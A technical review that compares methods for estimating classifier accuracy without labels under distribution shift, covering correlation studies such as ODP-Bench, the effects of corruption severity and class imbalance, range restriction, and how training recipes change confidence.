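The paper reports an average $R^2$ over the four setups of 0.984 for the nuclear norm, 0.971 for confidence optimal transport (COT), 0.891 for ATC and 0.795 for average energy. Some of the paper's overall averages do not match the individual rows. The largest discrepancy is for class entropy, which has a reported average of 0.914, but its rows average about 0.83. The lower figure would move class entropy from fifth place among the 12 scores to eleventh.

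The nuclear norm's main advantage is consistency, as its $R^2$ never falls below 0.96. Average confidence does almost as well for some models and badly for others. On ImageNet-C, its $R^2$ is 0.970 for ViT, a transformer, and 0.543 for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. A line fitted to ViT's scores leaves errors about 17% as large as those from guessing the average accuracy, compared with 68% for ConvNeXt. On the bird photographs, average confidence has an $R^2$ of 0.861 for ResNet-50 and 0.533 for ResNet-101, a deeper version of the same architecture. Its average $R^2$ on ImageNet-C, 0.876, describes none of the five models well, since four are at 0.93 or above and ConvNeXt is far lower.

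The choice of test sets also affects the results. For ConvNeXt, the $R^2$ of average confidence is 0.543 on ImageNet-C and 0.969 on ImageNet-3D. On ImageNet-3D, ATC outperforms the nuclear norm for all five models.

Results can differ even when the model name and test sets are the same. In the 2023 paper, average confidence had an $R^2$ of 0.894 for ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C, far above the later 0.543, while the nuclear norm had 0.967 both times. Different trained weights under the same name could explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a published $R^2$ for average confidence is a poor guide to how closely the score will track accuracy for another model.

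### Changes in the mix of classes

Corruption leaves the labels unchanged, so all the test sets in ImageNet-C have the same even mix of classes, which real data often lack. Deng and colleagues tested how much this matters by making versions of ImageNet-C in which some classes are rarer than others. They set the ratio $m$ of the rarest class to the most common to 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and compared ViT's results with the line fitted on the balanced sets.

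Average confidence and difference of confidences (DoC) stayed close to the line at every ratio. Class entropy and the class transport distance, which measure only spread, did poorly throughout. The nuclear norm, COT and two other scores that combine confidence with spread were reliable when $m$ was 0.4 or more and unreliable below that.

A calculation shows why. Suppose a two-class model is always right and almost fully confident. If a share $q$ of the images belongs to the first class, the normalised nuclear norm is

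$$\frac{\sqrt{q}+\sqrt{1-q}}{\sqrt 2}$$

The score is 1 when the two classes are equally common, 0.98 when one is 0.4 times as common as the other, and 0.89 when it is 0.1 times as common. Accuracy is 100% in all three cases. A clinic that starts to see fewer patients with tumours could therefore get a false alarm about a model that works as well as before.

### The role of severity

The test sets in ImageNet-C differ in the severity as well as the kind of corruption. Greater severity usually makes images harder to recognise and the model's predictions less certain. Score and accuracy then fall together, even if the score cannot be used to tell which of two equally severe corruptions lowers accuracy more.

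An invented example with three corruptions at three severities shows how strong this effect can be. Each cell gives the score, then the accuracy.

| | Blur | Noise | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low severity | 0.80 / 70% | 0.82 / 68% | 0.84 / 66% |
| Medium severity | 0.60 / 50% | 0.62 / 48% | 0.64 / 46% |
| High severity | 0.40 / 30% | 0.42 / 28% | 0.44 / 26% |

Within each severity, the score ranks the corruptions in reverse order, so $\rho$ is −1 in every row. Over all nine test sets, the rank differences are 2, 0 and 2 in each row, and their squares add up to 24:

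$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times 24}{9\times 80}=0.8$$

$R^2$ is even higher, at 0.96. An engineer could use this score to notice that images have become much worse, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether blur or noise was the bigger problem.

With the 19 corruptions and five severities of ImageNet-C, the effect can be even larger. If every test set at one severity were harder than every set at the severity below, a score that ranked the severities correctly but ordered the corruptions within each at random would have an expected $\rho$ of 0.96. A score that reversed the order within each severity would still have a $\rho$ of 0.92. In practice the severities overlap because some corruptions do much less damage than others, so severity alone would produce lower values.

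A sufficiently high $\rho$ therefore rules out the worst case, in which the score orders the corruptions badly within each severity. In the 2023 paper, the nuclear norm has a $\rho$ of 0.995 for ViT on ImageNet-C, which corresponds to a typical error of under three places in a ranking of 95. Errors that small exclude the worst case, but a lower $\rho$ leaves more doubt.

Severity also makes it hard to tell good scores from mediocre ones. On CIFAR-10-C, all five scores in the 2023 paper have a $\rho$ of at least 0.98 for all three networks, although $R^2$ is as low as 0.81. Computing a separate correlation for each severity would be a more demanding test, but both papers by Deng and colleagues pool all severities in their main results.

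### Do natural test sets follow the same line?

Defenders of the design can reply that natural test sets, which have no severity setting, fall near the line fitted on corruptions. In the scatter plots of Deng and colleagues (2023), natural sets lie close to this line when the score is the nuclear norm. With the other scores, two sets lie clearly off the line: ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. The close fit with the nuclear norm is better evidence than another correlation over corruptions, because nobody tuned the natural sets to make score and accuracy fall together.

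However, there are only ten such sets: six for ImageNet, three for CIFAR-10 and one for CUB-200. Five are attempts to collect the original test set again by the same procedure, so their shifts are fairly mild. The paper also adds 200 sets made by applying three randomly chosen corruptions of new types to CIFAR-10, and these scattered around the old line for every score tested. That result extends the finding to new corruptions, but not to natural shift.

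Some predictors work well on corruptions but poorly on natural shifts. Guillory and colleagues fitted lines on one group of ImageNet corruptions and tested them on other corruptions and on natural shifts. On the other corruptions, the Fréchet distance and DoC tied for the lowest mean absolute error, at 3.9 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for plain average confidence. On natural shifts, DoC's error was 5.0 points and that of average confidence was 9.2, while the Fréchet distance did worse than both.

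Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, found a similar drop. With a ResNet18 network, the Fréchet distance had an $R^2$ of 0.950 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 0.143 on Office-31, which has photographs of office objects from three sources. The $R^2$ of their own score, which measures how much the new data would change the model's last layer in one training step, fell from 0.971 to 0.675. But the two settings differ in more than the type of shift. For Office-31, they trained a separate network on each source and tested it on the other two, so the correlation has only six points and mixes three sets of weights.

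The shortage of natural test sets led Sun, Leng and colleagues (2023), in *CIFAR-10-Warehouse*, to collect 180 new ones with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. They gathered 143 from image searches that varied the colour, the style and the search engine, and generated the other 37 with an image model. For each test set, they fitted a line on the remaining 179 and used it to estimate the accuracy. The following errors are averages over all the predictors they tested, for one ResNet44 classifier:

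| Test sets | MAE in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Corrupted images | 3.62 |
| Photographs found by keyword | 5.26 |
| Generated images | 6.98 |
| Cartoons found by keyword | 9.14 |
| All 180 new sets | 6.65 |

The relationship between score and accuracy is looser on these images. The higher errors are not due only to fitting the lines on corruptions, because most of the sets behind each line were themselves real images. The nuclear norm also did worse, with an average error over 40 classifiers of 5.48 points on the new sets, compared with 3.58 on corrupted images. The average error for a single classifier ranged from about 2 to 12 points on the new sets, compared with 2 to 6 on corrupted ones.

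### Ranking cities and product categories

When test sets come from ordinary variation between places or topics, accuracy may differ by only a few points. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) studied this case with two text datasets in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* GeoOLID contains more than 14,000 tweets from 15 US cities, labelled as offensive or not. The other dataset contains Amazon reviews from 15 product categories, with 3,000 reviews per category, labelled as positive, neutral or negative.

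The method uses a base classifier to label the texts and an error predictor to guess whether each label is wrong. The error predictor learns from labelled examples from one city or category. It needs no labels for the others, where the estimated accuracy is the share of texts with no predicted error. The authors then compute $\rho$ between estimated and true accuracy across the domains, repeat this with each domain as the source of labels, and average the results. The base classifiers were a linear model, the small language model RoBERTa, and two large language models, GPT-4o-mini and LLaMa-3.1-8B.

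| Error predictor | Average $\rho$, cities | Average $\rho$, product categories |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.126 | 0.346 |
| RoBERTa | 0.419 | −0.057 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.527 | −0.086 |
| LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.625 | 0.392 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.635 | −0.015 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.314 | −0.139 |

Even the best results are far below those on corrupted images. Gemma, the best predictor for cities, is useless for product categories.

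Rammouz and colleagues say that a reliable ranking requires true accuracies that differ enough between domains and predicted errors that match the base classifier's actual mistakes. To support the first condition, they note that accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points across the cities but only 1.5 across the product categories. This is an example of range restriction, in which correlation falls because the items compared differ little. With 3,000 reviews per category, chance alone moves a measured accuracy of 70% by about 0.8 points, so even a perfect predictor could not recover the whole ranking.

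The two datasets also differ in task and number of classes, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of spread. The study therefore ran a simulation that added errors to the base classifier's answers and gradually widened the gap between the best and worst domain. The average $\rho$ rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, and the rankings were more stable when the added errors fell on texts that the error predictor had already marked as likely mistakes. The language models in this study are much weaker than current ones. Newer error predictors may do better on the second condition, but they cannot change how much the true accuracies differ.

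### Monitoring one model and choosing between several

A high correlation in the fixed-model design supports using a score to monitor a deployed model. If the score falls well below its usual range, accuracy has probably fallen too, provided the mix of classes is stable and the shift resembles those in the test. The evidence is strongest for large drops and much weaker for changes of two or three points, or for deciding at which of two similar hospitals the model is less accurate.

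Because results vary so much between models, a team that wants to monitor its own classifier should compute the correlation for that classifier rather than rely on a published average. It can start with corrupted copies of its own labelled test images, preferably computing the correlation separately at each severity, and then add whatever labelled natural data it has.

The design cannot show that a model with a higher score is more accurate than one with a lower score, because each model has its own line. In the grid of models A, B and C, the score tracked accuracy perfectly for each model, but the worst model had the highest score on every test set. When Deng and colleagues ranked models on a single test set, several scores that had done well for individual models did much worse.

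Converting each model's score to an accuracy with its own line would correct for this, but only if both lines still fit the new data and their errors are smaller than the difference in accuracy between the models. DoC, the best method in the tests by Guillory and colleagues, was off by an average of 5 points under natural shift, which is often more than the difference between two models under serious consideration.

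## Many models on one test set, repeated over 29 test sets

The fixed-test-set design correlates scores with accuracies down a column of the grid, which tests whether a score can help someone choose between models. Yu and colleagues presented ODP-Bench, a large study of this kind, at the computer vision conference ICCV in October 2025. It covers 1,444 trained models, 29 OOD test sets and ten predictors. For each test set and predictor, Yu and colleagues compute Spearman's $\rho$ between the models' scores and their accuracies, and they call the predictor effective on that test set if $\rho$ is above 0.7.

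Most of the pools mix many architectures. Earlier papers often computed each correlation within a single architecture and reported values above 0.95. Yu and colleagues consider this impractical because a real collection of candidate models usually contains several architectures. All models in a pool are tested on the same images, so differences in corruption severity cannot inflate the correlation as they can when one model is tested on many corrupted test sets.

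### The models and the predictors

The authors downloaded the ImageNet models and trained the rest.

| Test sets | Source of the models | Models per test set |
|---|---|---|
| 8 variants of ImageNet | Ready-made networks from the public library Torchvision | 109 |
| 5 variants of CIFAR-10 | 19 architectures, trained from scratch three times each | 57 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 36 architectures, trained from scratch three times each | 108 |
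| 6 sets from WILDS, a collection of shifts met in real applications | Networks fine-tuned on each dataset; 30 architectures for images | 90 for images, 30 for text |
| 6 domain generalisation sets | Two architectures, three sets of starting weights, five random seeds | 30 per split |
| 3 subpopulation sets | The same recipe | 30 |

The paper prints 39 models for one of the text datasets, Amazon, but the total of 1,444 only adds up with 30.

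The domain generalisation sets divide their images into domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. In each split, one domain is held out for testing and the models are trained on the others. If a set has six domains, two are held out at a time. $\rho$ is computed for each split and the results are averaged. The figure for PACS is therefore an average of four correlations, each over 30 models, many of which differ only in their random seed.

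Yu and colleagues left out predictors that require additional training, such as projection norm. Projection norm trains a second network on the classifier's predicted labels and measures how much the two networks' parameters differ.

Of the ten predictors they kept, only neighbourhood invariance is new here. It measures how consistently the model labels altered copies of each test image. They did not run it on the two text datasets because there is no equally simple way to alter a text.

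The benchmark describes difference of confidences (DoC) as the change in average confidence and does not mention in-distribution accuracy, which Guillory and colleagues include in their estimate. Omitting that accuracy does not affect a correlation for a single model, where it is constant, but it can affect a correlation across models. If the benchmark's code omits it, a weak model whose confidence hardly falls can outrank a strong one whose confidence falls slightly more.

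### Results by type of shift

The number after each test set is how many predictors have a $\rho$ above 0.7. The averages leave out meta-distribution energy (MDE) because its intended direction is unclear.

| Type of shift | Test sets | Average $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic corruption | CIFAR-10-C (9), CIFAR-100-C (9), ImageNet-C (4), TinyImageNet-C (2) | 0.76 |
| Background | NICO++ (9) | 0.87 |
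| Artistic style | OfficeHome (5), PACS (5), ImageNet-Sketch (4), ImageNet-R (4), DomainNet (2) | 0.65 |
| Time or region | FMoW (4), ImageNet-Vid (3) | 0.49 |
| Data collection | ImageNet-V2 (5), CIFAR-10.1 (4), CIFAR-10.2 (4), STL-10 (4), CINIC-10 (4), Camelyon17 (2), Amazon (2), VLCS (1) | 0.47 |
| Camera position | ObjectNet (5), iWildCam (0), TerraInc (0) | 0.45 |
| Experimental batch | RxRx1 (6) | 0.44 |
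| Images chosen to fool a model | ImageNet-A (1) | 0.32 |
| Demographics | CivilComments (2) | 0.07 |
| Subpopulation | Waterbirds (1), CheXpert (1), CelebA (0) | −0.06 |

The paper counts three effective predictors on Amazon and on CivilComments, but only two of its published correlations exceed 0.7 in each case.

Yu and colleagues conclude that current predictors handle synthetic corruptions well and generally fail under natural shift. The average is higher for the four corrupted sets (0.76) than for the 22 sets with natural shifts (0.50), but the two groups also use different models. Among the test sets that share the 57 CIFAR-10 models, the average is 0.92 on the corrupted images and 0.57 on the four natural sets. Among those that share the 109 ImageNet models, the averages are close, at 0.63 on the two corrupted sets and 0.57 on the six natural ones. ObjectNet, which has unusual viewpoints,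 has a higher average than ImageNet-C.

Results on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are thus a poor guide to results on other test sets, including other corrupted ones. These two sets are among those that papers in this field use most.

The correlation also depends on whether a study varies the test set or the model. In the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues, the nuclear norm had a $\rho$ of 0.995 for the ViT network across the corrupted versions of ImageNet. In ODP-Bench, its $\rho$ on ImageNet-C is 0.596 across the 109 models.

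### The same predictor on different test sets

Every predictor has at least one test set on which its correlation is negative.

| Predictor | Test sets with $\rho$ above 0.7 | Highest $\rho$ | Lowest $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 20 | 0.996, ImageNet-V2 | −0.637, Camelyon17 |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | 19 | 0.993, ImageNet-V2 | −0.095, ImageNet-Vid |
| COTT | 18 | 0.990, CIFAR-10-C | −0.883, Waterbirds |
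| Neighbourhood invariance | 15 of 27 | 0.929, NICO++ | −0.786, CheXpert |
| Confidence optimal transport (COT) | 7 | 0.980, CIFAR-10-C | −0.960, Waterbirds |
| Nuclear norm | 7 | 0.934, CIFAR-10-C | −0.779, CivilComments |
| Dispersion score | 7 | 0.903, CIFAR-10-C | −0.850, CivilComments |
| DoC | 5 | 0.958, ImageNet-V2 | −0.752, CheXpert |
| MaNo | 4 | 0.846, NICO++ | −0.472, CheXpert |

The four most successful predictors rely on quite different evidence: agreement between models, confidence, class frequencies and stability under small changes to the input. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that nobody yet knows which approach is most promising.

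Test sets that look similar can give correlations of opposite sign. RxRx1 and Camelyon17 both contain microscope images. The shift is between experimental batches in RxRx1 and between hospitals in Camelyon17. Agreement has a $\rho$ of 0.979 on RxRx1 and −0.637 on Camelyon17.

The number of classes may be part of the reason. RxRx1 has 1,139 classes, so models that are both wrong about an image will rarely choose the same wrong class. Camelyon17 has only two classes, so models that are both wrong always agree. If unfamiliar staining causes many models to make the same errors, they can agree often and still have low accuracy. This can't be the whole explanation, because agreement reaches 0.818 on CivilComments, which also has two classes.

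### Why predictors fail on subpopulation sets

Each of the three subpopulation sets contains only the group on which models usually do worst: waterbirds photographed on land, blond men, and ill female patients. Yu and colleagues suggest that the predictors fail because the models are overconfident about these groups. For example, most blond faces in CelebA are female, so a model can learn to associate blond hair with women. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but does not define the class. The model then labels a blond man "not blond" with high confidence, and a confidence-based predictor treats the mistake as reliable.

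However, each of these test sets also contains only one class. To test whether this alone causes the failures, the authors returned to PACS, where they know of no strong spurious correlation, and computed $\rho$ separately for each of its seven classes. They used five predictors that do not need a variety of classes: ATC, DoC, neighbourhood invariance, MaNo and agreement. Averaged over the five predictors, $\rho$ ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across the classes, compared with 0.72 on PACS as a whole. Because the predictors did not fail on these single-class test sets, the authors conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures.

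The check is informative for those five predictors, but it leaves out COT and COTT, which have the most strongly reversed rankings on the subpopulation sets. For these two, the class frequencies are enough to explain the failure. COT holds the test labels to the class mix of the validation data. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the validation images shows blond hair and the test set contains only blond people. A model with accuracy $a$ then labels a share $a$ of the test images "blond". If its predictions are nearly certain, COT has to change the labels of a share $|a-\pi|$, and

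$$\hat{\varepsilon}\approx|a-\pi|$$

If $\pi$ is 20%, a model that recognises 40% of the blond men gets an estimated error of 20%, and one that recognises 70% gets 50%. Above 20% accuracy, every gain in accuracy raises COT's estimated error by the same amount, so the ranking is backwards even if nothing is wrong with the model's confidence.

The nuclear norm has a related problem because it is higher when predictions are spread evenly across classes. For confident two-class models on a single-class test set, the norm rises with accuracy up to 50% and then falls.

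PACS also differs from the subpopulation sets in having seven classes instead of two. ODP-Bench has only five two-class test sets: Camelyon17, CivilComments, Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert. When MDE is excluded, these five have the lowest average correlations of the 29. The PACS check cannot rule out that having two classes causes the failures. The low correlations do not prove it either, since three of the five are the subpopulation sets, and CivilComments also involves demographic groups.

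A more direct test would compare blond men with blond women in CelebA. Both groups belong to the same class of the same two-class task, but the spurious correlation pushes the model toward the wrong class only for the men. If the predictors ranked models well on blond women, that would be much stronger evidence for the paper's explanation.

Overconfidence also doesn't explain why results differ so much between the three sets. DoC has a $\rho$ of 0.825 on Waterbirds and −0.752 on CheXpert. The dispersion score has a positive $\rho$ on all three sets, with 0.475 on Waterbirds, 0.602 on CelebA and 0.782 on CheXpert.

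### Changed inputs and changed labels

NICO++ is the clearest exception among the natural shifts, with nine effective predictors. Its images show 60 classes of objects against six backgrounds or conditions, such as grass, water and dim light. Yu and colleagues attribute the good results to the kind of shift. A new background mostly causes covariate shift, which changes the inputs that occur, rather than concept shift, which changes the label that belongs to a given input. For example, a dog on grass and a dog on a rock are both labeled as dogs.

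For evidence, they cite measurements from *NICO++* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset. To measure covariate shift, *NICO++* trains two networks to disagree as much as possible in one domain and as little as possible in the other. The more the inputs differ between the domains, the further apart the two rates of disagreement can be. To measure concept shift, it trains one network on each domain and compares the labels that the two networks give to images from both domains. This gives one value for each domain's images, and the paper reports the lower and the higher one. The last column of the table gives the average $\rho$ in ODP-Bench, again without MDE.

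| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift, lower value | Concept shift, higher value | Average $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 | 0.87 |
| OfficeHome | 0.238 | 0.353 | 0.505 | 0.75 |
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 | 0.70 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 | 0.56 |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 0.523 | 0.37 |

NICO++ fits the explanation well. It has the largest covariate shift and by far the smallest concept shift, and predictors work best on it. The other four datasets give little further support. PACS has the most concept shift by the lower value, yet predictors do better on it than on DomainNet or VLCS. The higher value matches the correlations somewhat better, but VLCS still does not fit.

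Another problem is that the measure counts a network's mistakes as concept shift even when the correct labels have not changed. For example, a network trained on photographs may fail to recognise a sketch of a dog. A dataset can therefore get a high value simply because networks transfer poorly to it. The low values for NICO++ may then mean only that predictors rank models well where models generalise well. This claim is weaker than the one about changed labels, and less useful to someone without labels for the new data.

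### Corruption severity

Yu and colleagues also tested whether accuracy is harder to predict under stronger shifts. They evaluated neighbourhood invariance separately at each of the five severities of ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C, and found that its $\rho$ fell as severity rose. They did not repeat this test for the other nine predictors.

This finding affects how to read the main results, because the benchmark includes all five severities for CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C but only the highest for ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C, partly to save computing time. This difference may partly explain why nine predictors are effective on CIFAR-10-C and only four on ImageNet-C, but ImageNet-C's larger number of classes or different pool of models may also contribute. The published results do not separate these causes.

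The severity of a shift does not alone determine how well the predictors work. As the paper points out, NICO++ and ObjectNet are also large shifts, and many predictors succeed on them.

### The cut-off and the choice of test sets

The threshold of 0.7 has no special meaning. If score and accuracy roughly follow a joint normal distribution, the score identifies the better of two models about three times in four at a $\rho$ of 0.7, and about nine times in ten at 0.95. Whether three in four is good enough depends on how serious a wrong choice would be.

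Many correlations lie close to the 0.7 cut-off. The benchmark contains 102 above it. With a cut-off of 0.65 there would be 113, and ObjectNet would have eight effective predictors instead of five. With a cut-off of 0.75 there would be 82, and ImageNet-Vid would have none instead of three. A difference of 0.05 is small compared with the uncertainty of a correlation over 30 models, so the counts are only a rough guide.

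Averages over test sets also depend heavily on which sets are included. Over all 29 sets, ATC has the highest average $\rho$ at 0.68, followed by agreement at 0.67 and COTT at 0.59. Without the three subpopulation sets, the order is reversed, with COTT at 0.76, agreement at 0.74 and ATC at 0.73. Someone choosing a predictor would therefore pick COTT if they expected a stable mix of classes and avoid it otherwise.

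COT and COTT assume that class frequencies stay stable, which Lu and colleagues list as a limitation. They report that a change in these frequencies led COTT to overestimate the error on CivilComments, where its estimates were off by 4.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.2 for COT. MDE has a similar weakness. Peng and colleagues found that its accuracy estimates got much worse when the rarest class was at most a fifth as common as the most common one, and in a subpopulation set one class is missing altogether.

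Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unfair to test COT and COTT on shifts that the methods weren't designed for. They include these results to show where the methods stop working and to keep the benchmark complete, and they add that a new method can be valuable without being the best on every dataset. These are good reasons to publish the correlations but weaker reasons to average them, because an average treats a test known to violate a method's assumptions like any other test.

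The 29 test sets are not independent either. Thirteen of them use the 57 CIFAR-10 models or the 109 ImageNet models, so a peculiarity of one pool can affect many results.

*STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) shows the same dependence on the test set. It ranked 44 chest X-ray models on images from four outside sources. ATC and agreement, two of the strongest predictors in ODP-Bench, had average $\rho$ values of only 0.38 and 0.32. This matches their poor results on CheXpert, where ODP-Bench gives 0.05 for ATC and −0.53 for agreement. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both methods because they predict accuracy, while *STAMP* measured how well the models rank patients with a disease above those without it.

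The study's own score, STAMP, uses no images from the new source at all. It takes pairs of familiar images that should get similar outputs, such as two X-rays of the same patient, and compares the differences in the model's outputs with those for random pairs:

$$\mathrm{STAMP}=1-\frac{\text{average squared difference for related pairs}}{\text{average squared difference for random pairs}}$$

Its $\rho$ was between 0.84 and 0.86 on three of the X-ray sets. On the fourth, which tests only for pneumonia, it was 0.31. It rose to 0.66 when Mahbub and Biswas computed the score for pneumonia alone, so much of the drop came from a mismatch between the diseases used to compute the score and the disease being tested.

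They also ranked 27 ImageNet models on five shifts. A version of STAMP that first recalibrates each model's confidence had a $\rho$ of 0.984 on ObjectNet, slightly above the best result in ODP-Bench, although the two model pools differ. Because the score never uses the test images, it ranks these models the same way for all five shifts. A score can therefore correlate highly with accuracy across models by reflecting how good they are in general, without any information about the new data.

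## The same scores tested on different pools of models

In 2025, two research groups published correlations for the same scores on many of the same test sets, but with different models. For ImageNet, ODP-Bench, by Yu and colleagues, used 109 networks from Torchvision, PyTorch's image library. Deng and colleagues used 180 networks from TIMM, another public library, and 90 zero-shot vision-language models such as CLIP.

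The two studies share five scores and 11 test sets. Each cell gives Spearman's $\rho$ first from ODP-Bench, then from the study by Deng and colleagues.

| Test set | Nuclear norm | ATC | DoC | MaNo | COT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.260 / 0.939 | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.958 / 0.988 | 0.149 / 0.566 | 0.357 / 0.828 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.500 / 0.975 | 0.961 / 0.981 | 0.480 / 0.955 | 0.343 / 0.834 | 0.582 / 0.951 |
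| ObjectNet | 0.674 / 0.952 | 0.794 / 0.962 | 0.640 / 0.926 | 0.672 / 0.896 | 0.706 / 0.917 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.325 / 0.942 | 0.742 / 0.950 | 0.338 / 0.953 | 0.414 / 0.898 | 0.404 / 0.872 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.135 / 0.839 | 0.503 / 0.828 | 0.208 / 0.880 | 0.209 / 0.781 | 0.122 / 0.757 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.526 / 0.879 | 0.717 / 0.992 | 0.423 / 0.969 | 0.524 / 0.827 | 0.556 / 0.867 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.511 / 0.885 | 0.780 / 0.992 | 0.364 / 0.968 | 0.511 / 0.825 | 0.541 / 0.872 |
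| CINIC-10 | 0.318 / 0.727 | 0.706 / 0.949 | −0.075 / 0.849 | 0.320 / 0.654 | 0.423 / 0.705 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.632 / 0.772 | 0.296 / 0.111 | −0.506 / 0.046 | 0.056 / 0.175 | 0.796 / 0.682 |
| DomainNet | 0.563 / 0.919 | 0.841 / 0.706 | 0.344 / 0.684 | 0.624 / 0.623 | 0.601 / 0.896 |
| iWildCam | 0.103 / 0.876 | 0.669 / 0.835 | 0.341 / 0.911 | 0.023 / 0.931 | 0.190 / 0.864 |

The second value is higher in 51 of the 55 cells. The difference of confidences (DoC) has the largest average gap, at 0.51, followed by the nuclear norm at 0.47. But only the nuclear norm goes from below ODP-Bench's threshold of 0.7 in ODP-Bench to above it in the other study on all 11 test sets. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) meets the threshold on eight test sets in ODP-Bench and ten in the other study.

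On ImageNet-V2, ATC ranks the models almost perfectly within each pool. The nuclear norm is close to useless for ranking Torchvision's networks but excellent for ranking the other pool, so its result depends on which library the models come from.

### Range restriction

A correlation depends on how much the models differ in accuracy. Suppose that in a wide pool the score follows accuracy along a straight line, with some scatter:

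$$s_i=\beta a_i+e_i$$

If the accuracies have standard deviation $\sigma_a$ and the scatter $e$ has standard deviation $\sigma_e$ and is unrelated to accuracy, Pearson's correlation is

$$r=\frac{\beta\sigma_a}{\sqrt{\beta^2\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

Now take a narrower pool whose accuracies have standard deviation $k\sigma_a$, with the same line and the same scatter. Measuring the score in units that give it a standard deviation of 1 in the wide pool makes $\beta\sigma_a=r$ and $\sigma_e^2=1-r^2$. The correlation in the narrow pool is then

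$$r'=\frac{rk}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2k^2}}$$

With $r=0.95$ and $k=0.3$, this gives a correlation of 0.285/0.423, or about 0.67. The score is as noisy as before, but the models' accuracies differ by less than a third as much.

According to the accuracies in PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, the 109 Torchvision networks in ODP-Bench range from 56.5% to 86.8% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points. Among the 50 that reach at least 80%, the standard deviation is only 1.7 points. A score with a correlation of 0.95 across all 109 networks would have a correlation of about 0.64 among those 50, which are the ones a user would seriously consider.

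ODP-Bench contains a real case of this in one split of NICO++, where ATC has a $\rho$ of 0.952 over all models but only 0.455 among the ten it scores highest. The correlation can also be higher in the smaller pool. On ImageNet-A, where most networks do badly, MaNo has a $\rho$ of 0.417 over the whole pool and 0.927 among the tenth it scores highest. The formula assumes equal scatter everywhere, but here MaNo orders the good networks much better than the poor ones. (The benchmark's main table gives 0.209 instead of 0.417 for the whole pool, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

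Could a narrower spread in ODP-Bench explain the disagreement between the two studies? Solving the formula for $k$ gives the ratio of spreads that would be needed:

$$k=\frac{r'/\sqrt{1-r'^2}}{r/\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

The published values are rank correlations, so the results are approximate.

| Test set | $k$ needed for the nuclear norm | $k$ needed for ATC | $k$ needed for DoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
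| ImageNet-R | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

All three scores in a row use the same two pools, so their ratios should be equal if the pools differed only in spread. On ImageNet-V2 the ratios range from 0.10 to 0.93. A ratio of 0.10 is also impossible on ImageNet-V2. If the Torchvision networks have a standard deviation of about 6 points there, as they do on ImageNet, the other pool would need a standard deviation of about 60 points, and percentages cannot have a standard deviation above 50 points.

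Range restriction may therefore contribute to the nuclear norm's result on ImageNet-V2, but it cannot fully explain it. The score must also scatter more widely around its line among the Torchvision networks. On CIFAR-10.1, a narrow spread of accuracies is a more plausible cause, because every score that both studies test correlates less well with accuracy in ODP-Bench. This is a conjecture, since neither study tabulates the accuracies of its CIFAR-10 networks.

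### Training recipes that change confidence

Scatter can come from differences in how people trained the networks. In PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021), the library's developers announced that they wanted to update its pretrained weights using better training methods. They also kept the old weights, so 24 architectures appear twice in the ODP-Bench pool, once with each version, and account for 48 of its 109 networks. The newer version is more accurate in every pair, by 0.3 to 4.7 points.

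Lightrun's *Improve the accuracy of Classification models by using SOTA recipes and primitives* reproduces the developers' proposal, which includes three techniques that tend to lower confidence. Label smoothing replaces the training target of 1 for the correct class with about 0.9 and shares the remaining 0.1 among all classes. Mixup blends two images and their labels. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion.

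A calculation for label smoothing shows what this can do to a ranking. Take a network that reproduces the smoothed targets exactly, is right about every image, and sees all 1,000 classes equally often. With smoothing of $\epsilon$ and $k$ classes, its normalised nuclear norm is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)(1-\epsilon)}{k}\approx 1-\epsilon$$

or 0.90. An older network that is fully confident and spreads its predictions evenly scores 1, even if a quarter of those predictions are wrong. Average confidence reverses the two networks in the same way. So does MaNo with the ordinary softmax, since smoothing lowers its value by the same tenth.

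ATC avoids this problem because it sets a separate threshold for each network. If a recipe lowers all confidences but keeps them in the same order, the threshold moves down with them and the estimate stays the same.

The results in ODP-Bench fit this account. On ImageNet-V2, $\rho$ is between 0.845 and 0.996 for ATC, COTT, agreement and neighbourhood invariance. The first two set thresholds for each network, and the other two use only the predicted classes. For the nuclear norm, MaNo and confidence optimal transport (COT), which compare raw probabilities between networks, $\rho$ is between 0.149 and 0.357. On ImageNet-R, it is between 0.742 and 0.926 for the first four methods and between 0.325 and 0.414 for the other three.

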